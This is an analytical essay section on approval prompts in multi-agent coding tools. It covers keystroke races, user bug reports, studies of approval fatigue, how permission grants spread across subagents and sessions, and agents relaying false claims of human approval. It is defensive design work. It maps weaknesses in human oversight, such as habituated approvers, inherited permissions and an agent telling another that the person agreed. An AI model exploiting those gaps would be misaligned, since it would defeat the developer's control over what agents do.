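Browsers handle the timing problem by briefly ignoring input after a prompt appears. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* recommends a delay of about 500 milliseconds for small dialogs and three seconds for large warnings. The problem also arises on websites that aren't malicious. Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles* describes a person who double-clicks on something in the browser, where the first click opens a permission prompt and the second lands on "Accept".

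Firefox's developers discussed delaying a prompt's dangerous button in a 2017 thread, *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*. In it, aswan passed on an explanation that the delay has to start after the prompt appears, because nobody can react to a prompt they haven't seen. The button for refusing can work at once. A later commenter added that the dangerous button doesn't need to look disabled, since anyone who reads the prompt will take longer than the delay and never notice it. The same commenter worried that 500 milliseconds was too short and preferred a full second.

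The bug affected people who left a window and came back. Firefox had started to keep its prompts open when this happened, but it didn't restart the timer, so a click made immediately on return counted. The developers fixed this in Firefox 54, apart from a remaining problem on Linux. NVD's *CVE-2024-2609*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a related flaw found years later, in which versions before Firefox 124 could let the delay run out while the window was not in focus.

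A developer who returns to a terminal after ten minutes in a web browser is in the same position, because even a prompt that has been waiting the whole time is new to them. Huang and colleagues' prototype restarts its timer when the window regains focus, when the sensitive part of the screen moves or changes size, and when something covering it goes away. A harness would also need to restart the timer when one request replaces another.

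Most approval prompts in a terminal take keys rather than clicks. The Chromium project warns against selecting the accept button by default, because someone pressing Enter repeatedly will accept a dialog they haven't read. In Chromium's source code (Debian's copy of *input_event_activation_protector.cc*), a protected dialog ignores repeated signals from a key the person is holding down. The delay also covers fresh key presses, unless the programmer has exempted them.

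The most effective defense in the double-click test was making the pointer leave and come back, which has no direct equivalent on a keyboard. A harness could get close by requiring the person to press one key to enter the prompt before the answer keys work. Codex's short-lived design of 25 February had this property, perhaps by accident, because the person had to switch to the child's thread before answering.

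### Two requests and one Enter key

Suppose a harness shows one approval prompt at a time, always in the same place, with the newest request on top. (The harness and the times in this example are invented.) Each prompt is a menu with three choices: "Allow once", "Allow for this session" and "Refuse". "Allow once" is highlighted initially. The arrow keys move the highlight, and Enter confirms the highlighted choice.

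`test-runner` asks to delete a folder of old reports. The developer wants to keep them and decides to refuse.

| Time | Event | Request on the screen | Highlighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | `test-runner` asks to delete `reports/` | `test-runner` | Allow once |
| 2.0 s | Developer presses Down | `test-runner` | Allow for this session |
| 2.2 s | Developer presses Down | `test-runner` | Refuse |
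| 2.3 s | `docs-researcher` asks to upload `out.tar.gz` | `docs-researcher` | Allow once |
| 2.4 s | Developer presses Enter | `docs-researcher` | Allow once (confirmed) |

The developer meant to refuse a deletion and has approved an upload. The label was correct throughout, but it had been on the screen for only a tenth of a second. The result would have been the same if the developer had pressed Down once, to allow the deletion for the whole session, and the upload request had arrived just before they pressed Enter.

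Several changes would have prevented this. A half-second delay would have discarded the Enter. Queuing new requests behind the one on the screen would have kept `test-runner`'s prompt in place. If "Refuse" had been highlighted by default, the Enter would have refused the upload, which would have been correct only by luck, and the deletion would still have been waiting.

Now suppose the developer has a slow connection and their display is 0.2 seconds behind. At 2.4 seconds they still see `test-runner`'s prompt with "Refuse" highlighted. They press Enter to refuse, but the harness approves the upload because it applies the key to whichever request is current on its side.

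If a separate program such as a code editor draws the prompt, it can fix this second race by sending back "refuse request 17" instead of a bare "Enter", so that the answer goes to the request the developer saw. The identifier would not have helped in the first race, because the request on the screen when the developer pressed Enter was the upload. A remote terminal connection sends only the key press, so the harness has no identifier to check and would need a delay long enough to cover both the lag and the developer's reaction time.

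A list of waiting agents has the same weakness if its order keeps changing. A new agent at the top pushes every other row down, possibly just as the developer clicks on one.

### What users have reported

Users have reported faults of this kind in several products. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the faults are, and the companies have confirmed only some of them.

The closest reported case to the invented race involved a single agent. In August 2025, a user of Cursor 1.5.5 was typing a message while the agent worked. Just before the user pressed Enter to send it, a prompt appeared for permission to check out files, presumably with a Git command that replaces current files with saved versions. The keypress approved the prompt, and the user lost work. According to the report, *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, Cursor had fixed this bug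 once before. Cursor replied with a request for a short video.

In Claude Code, a person can add a comment to a permission prompt. Shift+Tab was supposed to close the comment field, but it instead approved the edit and allowed further edits for the rest of the session, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026). Anthropic fixed this bug in version 2.1.235.

In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a second agent caused the interruption. *Subagent interrupts questions with command permission and empties input* (sbannink) describes a case in version 1.0.14 where the main agent asked the user a question while a subagent was exploring. As the user typed an answer, the subagent's request for permission to run a command interrupted the question, and the half-typed answer was lost. The issue has no one assigned to it, but GitHub may have fixed the problem since, as Releasebot's *Copilot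 CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 1.0.118 by late November.

Two users of Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, also lost text. *UI Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum about version 2.1.1, reports that an approval dialog wiped whatever the user was typing in the chat box. ElAmir_Mansour reported the same thing in *Prompt text clears when a permission dialog appears*, without giving a version. A respondent on the forum said the fault could not be reproduced and asked for the version and a recording.

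Lost text is mostly an annoyance, but it shows that the prompt and the message box were not properly separate. Keystrokes can also end up somewhere more harmful. In Cursor 1.5.9, according to *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, a pause for approval moved the text cursor into the open code file, so the rest of the user's message went into the code. Cursor's staff passed the report to their developers.

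Some prompts disappear before anyone answers them. *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears* (Sagi_Rabinovich, 2026) describes a case in Cursor 3.5.33 where the Allow button vanished after the user switched back and forth between the main thread and a subagent's thread. The subagent waited indefinitely, and the list of agents didn't show that it needed anything. Cursor's staff called this a known bug and suggested letting more commands run without approval or starting a new chat. They later said that version 3.17 would mark blocked subagents in the list, but that the missing prompt was still an open problem.

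Sagi_Rabinovich then reported a more serious problem: the button vanished again and the command ran, although the user was sure they had not clicked Allow. The staff treated this as a separate issue and asked for a new report with a recording and the user's auto-run settings, which could have let the command run without a click.

A similar disagreement arose over Cursor 3.3.30. In *Allow button on subagents misbehaving*, a user complained that clicking anywhere on a subagent's row approved its command, even when the user only meant to open the row and inspect it. Staff replied that the click only opened the subagent's view, where the approval was still waiting. The user answered that the click both opened the view and approved the command. If the user is right, people who opened the row to check the command, as a label is supposed to encourage, approved it by doing so.

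A prompt can also stay on screen after the person has answered it. In the Cursor 3.7.19 fault with three Allow buttons, Omry approved a command in the conversation, but the button on the status line stayed for some time. The staff advised people to use the button in the conversation because it remains accurate. Clicking a leftover button should do nothing, but in a badly designed harness it could approve the subagent's next request.

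### One list, and an identifier for every request

The shared record that Omry asked for would deal with both lingering and vanishing prompts. The harness keeps a single list of pending requests, and every button, badge and dialog is only a view of that list:

1. When the harness suspends a call, it adds an entry with a unique identifier, the requester and the exact action.
2. Every screen draws its prompt from the entry and sends the identifier back with the answer.
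3. The harness accepts the first answer to a pending entry, closes the entry and notifies every screen.
4. Any later answer to that entry has no effect.
5. If the agent stops or the request expires, the harness closes the entry without approving it.

The delay fits into the same scheme. Let $P$ be the set of pending identifiers, $t_v$ the time at which the request last became fully visible in a window that has focus, and $d$ the delay. An approval of request $i$ at time $t$ then counts only if

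$$i \in P \quad\text{and}\quad t - t_v \ge d$$

In the first race, $t - t_v$ is 0.1 seconds, so with $d$ at 0.5 the harness ignores the Enter. A click on a leftover button fails the other condition, because the request is no longer in $P$. (Whether the action that runs is the one in the entry is a separate matter, which the binding of approvals has to settle.)

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for a chat channel. SemaClaw is an open-source system for running personal agents, which all reach the person through one component, the PermissionBridge. When an agent's call needs approval, the bridge gives the request an identifier and posts it in Telegram with buttons to approve or deny. The request is also available on a web page. The bridge uses the identifier to match an answer from either place to the waiting agent, so several agents can wait at once without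 coordinating.

Separate messages also mean that a new request doesn't take over an older one's buttons, though it may push them up the screen. Zhu and colleagues list a request's contents as the tool's name, the arguments and the reason, but not the agent's name. The bridge could therefore return every answer to the right agent without the person knowing which agent that was. They also report no tests of how people used the bridge.

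When the person switches to another agent, Codex rebuilds the screen by replaying the stored events from that agent's thread, including approval requests. Without a filter, prompts that the person had already answered would come back. OpenAI's *fix: replay after /agent* added a record of which prompts are still pending, and Codex now replays only those prompts. The record changes when the person answers, when the command starts to run, and when the agent's turn ends or is cut short.

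The record identifies each command or file change by its particular call, but an answer to one of the agent's own questions contains only the identifier of the turn. If two questions are waiting in the same turn, Codex crosses off the older one when an answer arrives. This works because Codex's screen presents questions in the order they arrived. An interface that let people answer the second question first would cross off the wrong one.

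Another change, OpenAI's *app-server: Replay pending item requests on thread/resume*, deals with several programs connected to the same Codex session. When a program reconnects, Codex resends the waiting requests under their original identifiers. When somebody answers a request, or it lapses, Codex tells the other programs to remove their copies. Cursor needed the same kind of signal for its three buttons.

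Codex's test version goes further for questions, though not for approvals. According to Vaughan, a new question appears only as a number in a counter, and the person opens it when they are ready. Their unfinished message stays where it was, and the buttons for answering don't work while the agent's thread is unavailable. This kind of counter would also suit approval prompts from background agents. A prompt that never takes over the keyboard can't receive a key meant for something else, though the agent may wait longer for an answer.

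Expiry is harder to get right. A request shouldn't stay open forever, because an approval given an hour late may apply to an archive whose contents have changed. In SemaClaw, anything the person does extends the session, which prevents a slow approval from ending it but might also keep an old request open while the person talks about something else. At the other extreme, a setting that Anthropic added to Claude Code on 6 November 2026 immediately denies any call that would have waited for a prompt, including calls by subagents and teammates. The agent then continues without that call.

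An unanswered prompt shouldn't count as approved, whatever the time limit. Claude Code's multiple-choice questions used to continue if nobody answered, but Anthropic made that behavior optional and off by default in version 2.1.200. An expired request should also leave a record of the agent's name and the action it requested. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether a prompt expired or vanished because of a bug, and may not realize that `deployer` never uploaded the site.

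## Whether people notice the requester's name

The browser studies suggest that a correct label can stay on the screen long enough to read without changing what people do. The closest evidence for approval prompts comes from other dialogs that ask for a decision.

### A publisher's name in an installation dialog

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people notice who made the software they are about to install. In August and September 2012, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which showed an imitation Windows prompt to install Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in. About half of the participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and the others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros for the o's.

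The dialog reached 2,277 people, each of whom saw it once, in one of 12 designs. These are the results for five of them:

| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 2 points |
| Small pop-up asks the person to look at the publisher | 60 of 88 (68%) | 53 of 97 (55%) | 14 points |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 71 of 110 (65%) | 37 of 94 (39%) | 25 points |
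| Moving highlight, and no installing for five seconds | 56 of 94 (60%) | 30 of 96 (31%) | 28 points |
| Person must retype the publisher's name to install | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 27 points |

The name made almost no difference in the ordinary dialog. Afterwards, 55 of the 87 people who had seen the false name in that dialog couldn't identify it in a multiple-choice question.

The better designs made the name hard to miss, but some people noticed it and installed the software anyway. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software, 23 could later identify the name. In pilot tests, people who installed it despite noticing the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A developer might likewise notice that `docs-researcher` wants to upload a file and still approve the upload, trusting the sandbox to prevent harm.

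An agent's name is probably harder to use than a publisher's. A developer can see that "Miicr0s0ft" is misspelled, but to find a request from `docs-researcher` suspicious, they have to remember the agent's job and compare it with the command. But the developer may pay more attention because they have a stake in the project, while the game reviewers had little reason to care about Silverlight.

A second experiment, with 573 people, varied the action instead of the name. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With the ordinary dialog, 57% allowed the cookie and 51% allowed access to every file. People overlooked the action almost as much as they had overlooked the name, which weakens the case for prompts that show the exact command and leave out the requester.

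With a moving highlight and a ten-second delay, only 7 of 37 people granted access to all files, and 8 of 34 allowed the harmless cookie. The groups are small, but the delay seems to have discouraged people from approving either request without helping them tell the two apart.

The moving highlight suggests that a harness could put an agent's name in the choice itself, as in "Allow `docs-researcher` to run this once". The highlight started behind the words "this publisher" in the option to install, where the person was about to click, and spread from there to the publisher's name. The experiment did not test a choice worded like the example, so the benefit is a guess.

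### An app that is out of view

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 36 people used modified Android phones as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a protected resource, such as the person's location or text messages, and whether the app was visible at that moment. In one recorded case, Spotify, a music app, scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while someone was playing Solitaire, and nothing on the screen indicated that Spotify was doing this.

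The phones also took occasional screenshots at such moments. At the end of the week, the researchers went through some of these cases with each participant and asked whether they had expected the access and would have blocked it. At least 80% of participants would have blocked one or more requests, and overall they wanted to block about a third of the requests. Their answers depended on how private they considered the data and whether they understood why the app needed it.

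A background subagent is like Spotify in this example, because it works while another agent's conversation fills the screen. Many Android users consider which app is in front of them and whether the app making the request is visible. If developers judge prompts the same way, they may trust an unlabeled request from a background subagent as much as they would trust one from the main agent.

The parallel is limited because Android at that time asked for permissions when a person installed an app, so the participants saw no prompt when Spotify made its scan. The interview drew their attention to it later. The study therefore shows that people object to some requests once they think about them, but it does not show that they would notice the requester's name in the middle of other work.

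Few people read the permission requests Android showed at installation, and even fewer understood them, according to Wijesekera and colleagues, who cite a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues. An agent's label would therefore be more useful if it briefly described the agent's job, as in `docs-researcher (reads web pages)`, instead of giving only a name the developer may not remember.

### What repetition does

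People rarely install plug-ins, but a developer may answer dozens of prompts from agents in a day. Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt as similar prompts repeat. When it comes from having to approve too much, people often call it approval fatigue.

In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues deliberately habituated 872 people to a dialog. Participants answered the same dialog as many times as they could for five minutes. One field showed how many dialogs they had answered, and "Yes" was the only available choice. Later, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers recorded how many people did so the first time the instruction appeared.

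With the ordinary dialog, 14% of people responded immediately. The rate never rose above 20% with yellow text on black, which had worked very well on people who saw it only once. Most people in these groups didn't press "No" at all before the time ran out. In the designs that forced people to wait or do something with the field, between 44% and 74% responded immediately, and retyping had the highest rate.

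A harness that prints the requester's name in a bright color might therefore work well in a short demonstration and poorly by the end of a week. The experiment exaggerates the problem, though. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes it as artificial. The field in the experiment contained nothing useful until it changed, whereas a requester's name is at least sometimes informative from the beginning.

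Forcing people to interact with the name takes time. One design made them drag the pointer across the field, which took a median of 37 seconds on the first attempt and under five seconds with practice. Even then, it added three to four seconds to each dialog. In the earlier invented example, labels saved 11.4 seconds per request, so a forced step on all 100 requests would use up about a third of that saving. If the harness required the step only for the ten requests from the web-reading agent, it would add 30 to 40 seconds in total.

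Changing a warning's appearance can also keep people's attention. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to study how such changes reduce habituation. One of them, Anthony Vance, later told a security conference that small but noticeable changes make alerts harder to ignore (CIO, 2017). The effect may not last. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which a new design made people more alert, but they became habituated again when the old design returned.

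Randomly varying an agent's label would be a poor choice, because people need to know where to find the name and what a genuine label looks like. Changes to the label should instead reflect a change of requester. A harness could keep the label in one place and emphasize it only when the requester differs from the one in the previous prompt. A developer who had just approved five requests from `test-runner` would then get a visible signal that the sixth came from `docs-researcher`. If agents took turns, however, the signal would appear constantly and people would soon get used to it.

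### What developers report

The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues give some idea of what people look at in an agent's prompt. Of those who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them. Some said they looked at specific details, with 31.8% looking at the named file and 25.2% at the command or title. A fifth said they approved by default. The published results include no figure for people who check which agent is asking. The survey's answer choices came from the interviews, so this may only mean that few interviewees mentioned it.

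A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said an agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Some 57.0% were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and two interviewees had become more willing to grant requests as they got to know particular agents or models. The requester's identity evidently affects some decisions, at least at the product level. This partly supports the critic's worry that a trusted name could make people relax.

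Salerno and colleagues conclude from these answers that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than a real preference. That is a sensible reading, but they didn't observe anyone answering prompts.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected services, which would include the upload in the website example.

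Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more, and a difference remained.

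These findings are associations in people's own reports. Approving without close review can also be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk, as Wu and colleagues point out. They present several explanations only as hypotheses for later work:

- Previewing an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions.
- Developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its prompts less closely.
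- Review becomes less close as the number of requests in a session grows.
- Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand.

The third hypothesis matters particularly for a shared interface, because each additional agent adds requests to the same session. The second, if true, would be a problem for anyone with several agents, since a person can watch only one or two conversations at a time. In the survey, 58% of developers already found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

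### People who did refuse

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested actual decisions, though in a simulation and with people from outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised one agent through an invented day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks, and the other 11 were necessary.

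Yan compared three approval methods. In the first group, 34 participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In the second, a model had already approved eight of the actions, and 44 participants decided the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. In the third, 35 participants first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the agent to ask.

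| Method | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model passes some, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People in the first group refused most of the excessive actions, while 94% of the necessary ones went ahead, so they clearly weren't approving everything by reflex. But they had only 18 decisions to make, in plain language, about an assigned task they knew. A developer looking at a child agent's `scp` command has none of these advantages.

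The third group had far fewer prompts than the first but approved a larger share of the excessive actions, so fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The approval rates are not entirely comparable, because this group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. Yan offers no firm explanation for the higher rate. This group also did worse overall. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excessive activity than deciding every action did.

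All three groups reported a high degree of control, so asking developers whether a label makes them feel informed would be a poor test of the label. Because the study had only one agent, it also can't show whether a name would have changed any of these decisions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an older figure of 93% from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced automatic review as a remedy for approval fatigue. Anthropic says most requests are probably safe and routine, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve reflexively.

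The rate alone can't show this. Let $p$ be the share of requests that would do harm, $c$ the share of harmful requests that people catch, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that they refuse anyway, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task. The overall approval rate is then

$$A = (1-p)(1-f) + p(1-c)$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.29%, as in the earlier invented example, and that $f$ is 3%. If people catch every harmful request, they approve 96.7% of all requests. If they catch only 13.6%, they approve 97.0%. Both figures round to 97%, even though people miss most of the harmful requests in the second case.

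Anthropic also compares the 3% refusal rate for single actions with the 39% rate for plans, which Claude sometimes presents before starting work. People may well read plans more carefully, but refusing a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so the two rates measure somewhat different things.

Better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

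Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so developers at work might catch more. The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation and Wu and colleagues' third hypothesis, but it could also occur because testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, and so may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

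Labels naming the requester can't help people who no longer see the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links weak review by users to 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The requester's name might have given the user a reason to open that file.

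### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the requester's label when several agents ask one person for approval. Yan's participants supervised a single agent, and Anthropic describes changing only the text of the command. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 people using each and 12 decisions per person, but the screens differed in what they showed about the action and its history, not in the agent's name.

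Two of Hossain and colleagues' screens contained the same facts and differed only in how they arranged them. A test of labels should likewise keep the command, layout and timing the same for everyone, so that only the label can explain any difference in the results.

The website project would make a suitable task. Participants would be developers who use coding agents. At the start they would read a short description of each agent's job, then work with the main agent on the page layout, with part of their pay depending on the result. Meanwhile three scripted child agents would send about 60 requests over 45 minutes. The researchers would assign each participant at random to one of five labels:

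| Condition | Label when `docs-researcher` asks |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| Main agent only | `main` |
| Requester | `docs-researcher` |
| Requester with job | `docs-researcher (reads web pages)` |
| Requester, retyped | `docs-researcher`, which the person must retype before approving |

Retyping would be too slow for ordinary use. Its purpose, as in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, is to show roughly how much a label could help if everyone read it.

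Most requests would be routine, but the researchers would also plant two kinds of test request. The first is a command that suits one agent's job but not another's, such as the `scp` upload. Each participant would see a given command only once, with half seeing it come from `deployer` and half from `docs-researcher`. The second is a command that is harmful whichever agent sends it, such as an upload to a server with one wrong letter in its address. This would sometimes come from `deployer` and sometimes from another agent, to test whether a trusted name makes people read the command less carefully.

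Test requests should appear at random positions, some among the first 15 prompts and some after the 45th. This would separate the effect of repetition from differences between fast and slow participants. There should be only a few, because a person who catches one will be more suspicious of the rest. A separate analysis of the first test request each person sees would also be wise.

The main measure would be the one in the installation dialog table, the difference between two approval rates:

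$$D = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{job fits}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{job does not fit})$$

Without a label, $D$ should be close to zero because the two groups see the same prompt. A useful label increases $D$, while one that only makes people nervous lowers both rates without changing $D$. The ten-second delay had roughly the latter effect.

The researchers would also record how long each answer took, how often people opened the requester's transcript before answering, and how well they did on the page layout. At the end, the researchers would ask, without warning, which agent had sent the last request. If people in the unlabeled group mostly named the agent whose conversation was on the screen, that would be direct evidence of the mistake labels are supposed to prevent.

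Twenty people per label would probably be too few. Suppose that 85% of people approve an unsuitable request without a label and 70% approve it with one. If only one such decision is counted per person, the study would need about 118 people in each condition, or 590 across all five, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If a plain name did no better than no label but retyping did much better, harness makers would have reason to require people to take some action before approving unusual requests. If a label raised $D$ but also led more people to approve `deployer`'s upload to the misspelled address, makers would have to weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other, or find a design that draws attention to the server's address as well as the agent's name.

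## How far an approval reaches, and who may pass one on

A developer can read the requester's name, judge the request sensibly and still give permission to agents not named in the prompt. An approval creates a grant, a permission that the harness acts on. The scope of a grant is the agents, actions and length of time it covers. Zhou and Zhang use "grant" for the authority an agent receives for a whole task, and "approval" for a confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens that authority. Under either usage, a single keypress can permit much more than the waiting call.

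### One answer, every agent

Suppose `test-runner` asks to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code's prompt for this command offers four choices: run it, run it and "don't ask again for: npm test *", run it and switch to auto mode (in which a model reviews actions), or refuse. The `*` stands for any further text. The developer picks the second choice because running tests is `test-runner`'s job.

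According to Anthropic, when someone gives a background subagent a lasting answer like this, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. `docs-researcher` can then presumably run `npm test` without asking. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that the answer extends to other custom subagents, but it says that built-in ones inherit the main conversation's permission rules. It also warns that an allow rule added for a plugin's subagent covers the entire session.

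`npm test` runs whatever code the project's test files contain, so the permission matters more for an agent that can also edit those files.

The grant outlasts the session too. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, approval of a file edit ends with the session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for the project. Claude Code normally saves the command approval as a rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Agents in those sessions have the permission as well, including any defined after the approval.

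One answer can also create several rules. If a command joins several smaller ones, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each one that needs approval, up to five.

Anthropic offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that the approval would allow. In the `npm test` example, the prompt shows which commands would be allowed but not which agents could run them. A correct label could add to the confusion, because a developer who sees `test-runner` above "don't ask again" will naturally assume that the permission applies only to `test-runner`.

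### What children inherit

According to OpenAI (2026), a person using Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. A new child agent inherits its parent's sandbox policy. Codex also reapplies any choices the person has made during the session, such as a change through the `/permissions` command. OpenAI says it does this even if the child's own definition sets different defaults.

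A developer who loosens the main agent's sandbox may later start a `docs_researcher` that has more access than its read-only definition suggests. OpenAI also recommends the read-only setting for restricting a single agent, so it would be wise to test which setting takes effect before relying on the read-only one.

According to OpenAI's documentation, a Codex child agent inherits permissions from its parent when it starts. OpenAI doesn't say whether a session-long approval given in a child's thread applies to other threads. In Claude Code, a lasting answer to a child's prompt also applies to the main conversation and, presumably, to the other children.

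In Claude Code, permission modes also pass from the main conversation to its subagents. If the main conversation is in auto mode, or in a mode that accepts edits or skips prompts, its subagents run in the same mode and Claude Code ignores the mode in their definitions. In the ordinary mode, a subagent's own setting applies, except that it can't skip prompts unless the main conversation does. A definition that makes a subagent ask more often therefore stops working when the developer switches the main conversation to one of the more permissive modes. If a background subagent's prompt offers a switch to auto mode, accepting it would presumably change the whole session too, because the switch lasts beyond the one call.

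A developer can still restrict one agent by adding a hook to its definition that runs only before that agent's tool calls. Anthropic's example is a database agent whose hook blocks any command containing a word such as `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. A hook on `docs-researcher` could likewise block `npm test`, even if the rest of the session is allowed to run it. Hooks can also approve calls, so a developer could write a grant for `test-runner` alone. But this requires writing a script in advance, and the example prompt offers no such option.

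### Grants for the session or for the requester

If four agents need the same command, a session-wide grant lets the developer answer one prompt instead of four. Limiting each grant to one running agent would require even more prompts, because every new copy of `test-runner` would have to ask again. Another reasonable argument for session-wide grants is that one person started the session, the agents use that person's account, and that person is responsible for the result whichever agent ran the command.

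Extra prompts can make people less careful and lead them to approve too much at once. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex with its checks off. A developer who has to approve `npm test` separately for each agent might write rules like these.

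The case for limiting a grant to the requester is that the developer's decision was about the requester. The developer approved the command because it suited `test-runner`'s job, and perhaps because `test-runner` hadn't been reading strangers' web pages. Neither reason applies to `docs-researcher`. If the harness shows the agent's name before the decision but ignores it afterwards, the label loses much of its benefit.

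The earlier invented example assumed 7,200 seconds per harm, 30 seconds per check, and a 2% chance of harm from the web-reading agent against 0.1% from the others. Suppose the developer in that example has given `test-runner` a lasting grant for a command, and later `deployer` calls the same command ten times and `docs-researcher` calls it twice.

| Grant | Time spent checking | Expected repair time | Total |
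|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 0 s | 72 s + 288 s | 360 s |
| Requester only | 90 s | 65 s | 155 s |

With requester-only grants, the developer checks `deployer`'s first call and gives it a lasting grant, then checks both calls by `docs-researcher`. If `docs-researcher` never uses the command, the result reverses, with 72 seconds for the session-wide grant and 95 for the requester-only grant. The requester-only grant is worth the trouble when one agent is much riskier than the rest and is likely to use the same command.

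A compromise would limit the grant to a type of agent, so that every `test-runner` could use it. This avoids repeated prompts for new copies, but if someone edits the definition of `test-runner`, the permission passes to an agent with different instructions. The harness would also need a rule for helpers, the agents that an approved agent starts. If a grant to `deployer` covers its helpers, the scope of the grant grows without the developer being asked again, but if it doesn't, each helper has to request its own approval.

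No version of a requester-only grant is a firm barrier within one session. `docs-researcher` can report that the tests need running, and the main agent may pass the job to `test-runner`, which has permission. The harness then treats the command as an ordinary permitted call, though this route does at least put another model between the web page and the command.

### When an agent says that the person agreed

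`deployer` might also tell `test-runner` that the developer has approved an upload. A relayed approval like this is one agent's claim to another that the person has approved something. The claim can be false without being a deliberate lie, as the earlier study of handover summaries showed.

In Claude Code, an agent's claim that the person approved something carries no authority. When one agent messages another, the harness labels the message as coming from another Claude session and not from the person. According to Anthropic, a teammate can't answer a permission prompt or consent on the person's behalf. A subagent's report arrives under a header stating that any approval claims in it are the subagent's own words.

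Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* applies the same principle to sessions that the person started separately. A message can't answer a waiting prompt, and Claude Code treats any command in the message as plain text. If acting on the message requires a permission that the receiving session lacks, the person sees the usual prompt.

In the ordinary mode, this has almost no downside. If the developer gave a lasting answer, the harness already has a rule and doesn't need `deployer` to report the approval. If the developer allowed one call by `deployer`, the approval never covered `test-runner`.

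Auto mode is harder because the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, can take the person's requests into account. Anthropic has the classifier treat a relayed approval as untrusted input. The classifier also reviews every message between agents before delivery and can block it. The drawback is that real approvals are also untrusted when relayed, so a developer who has already told one agent to go ahead may have to tell another.

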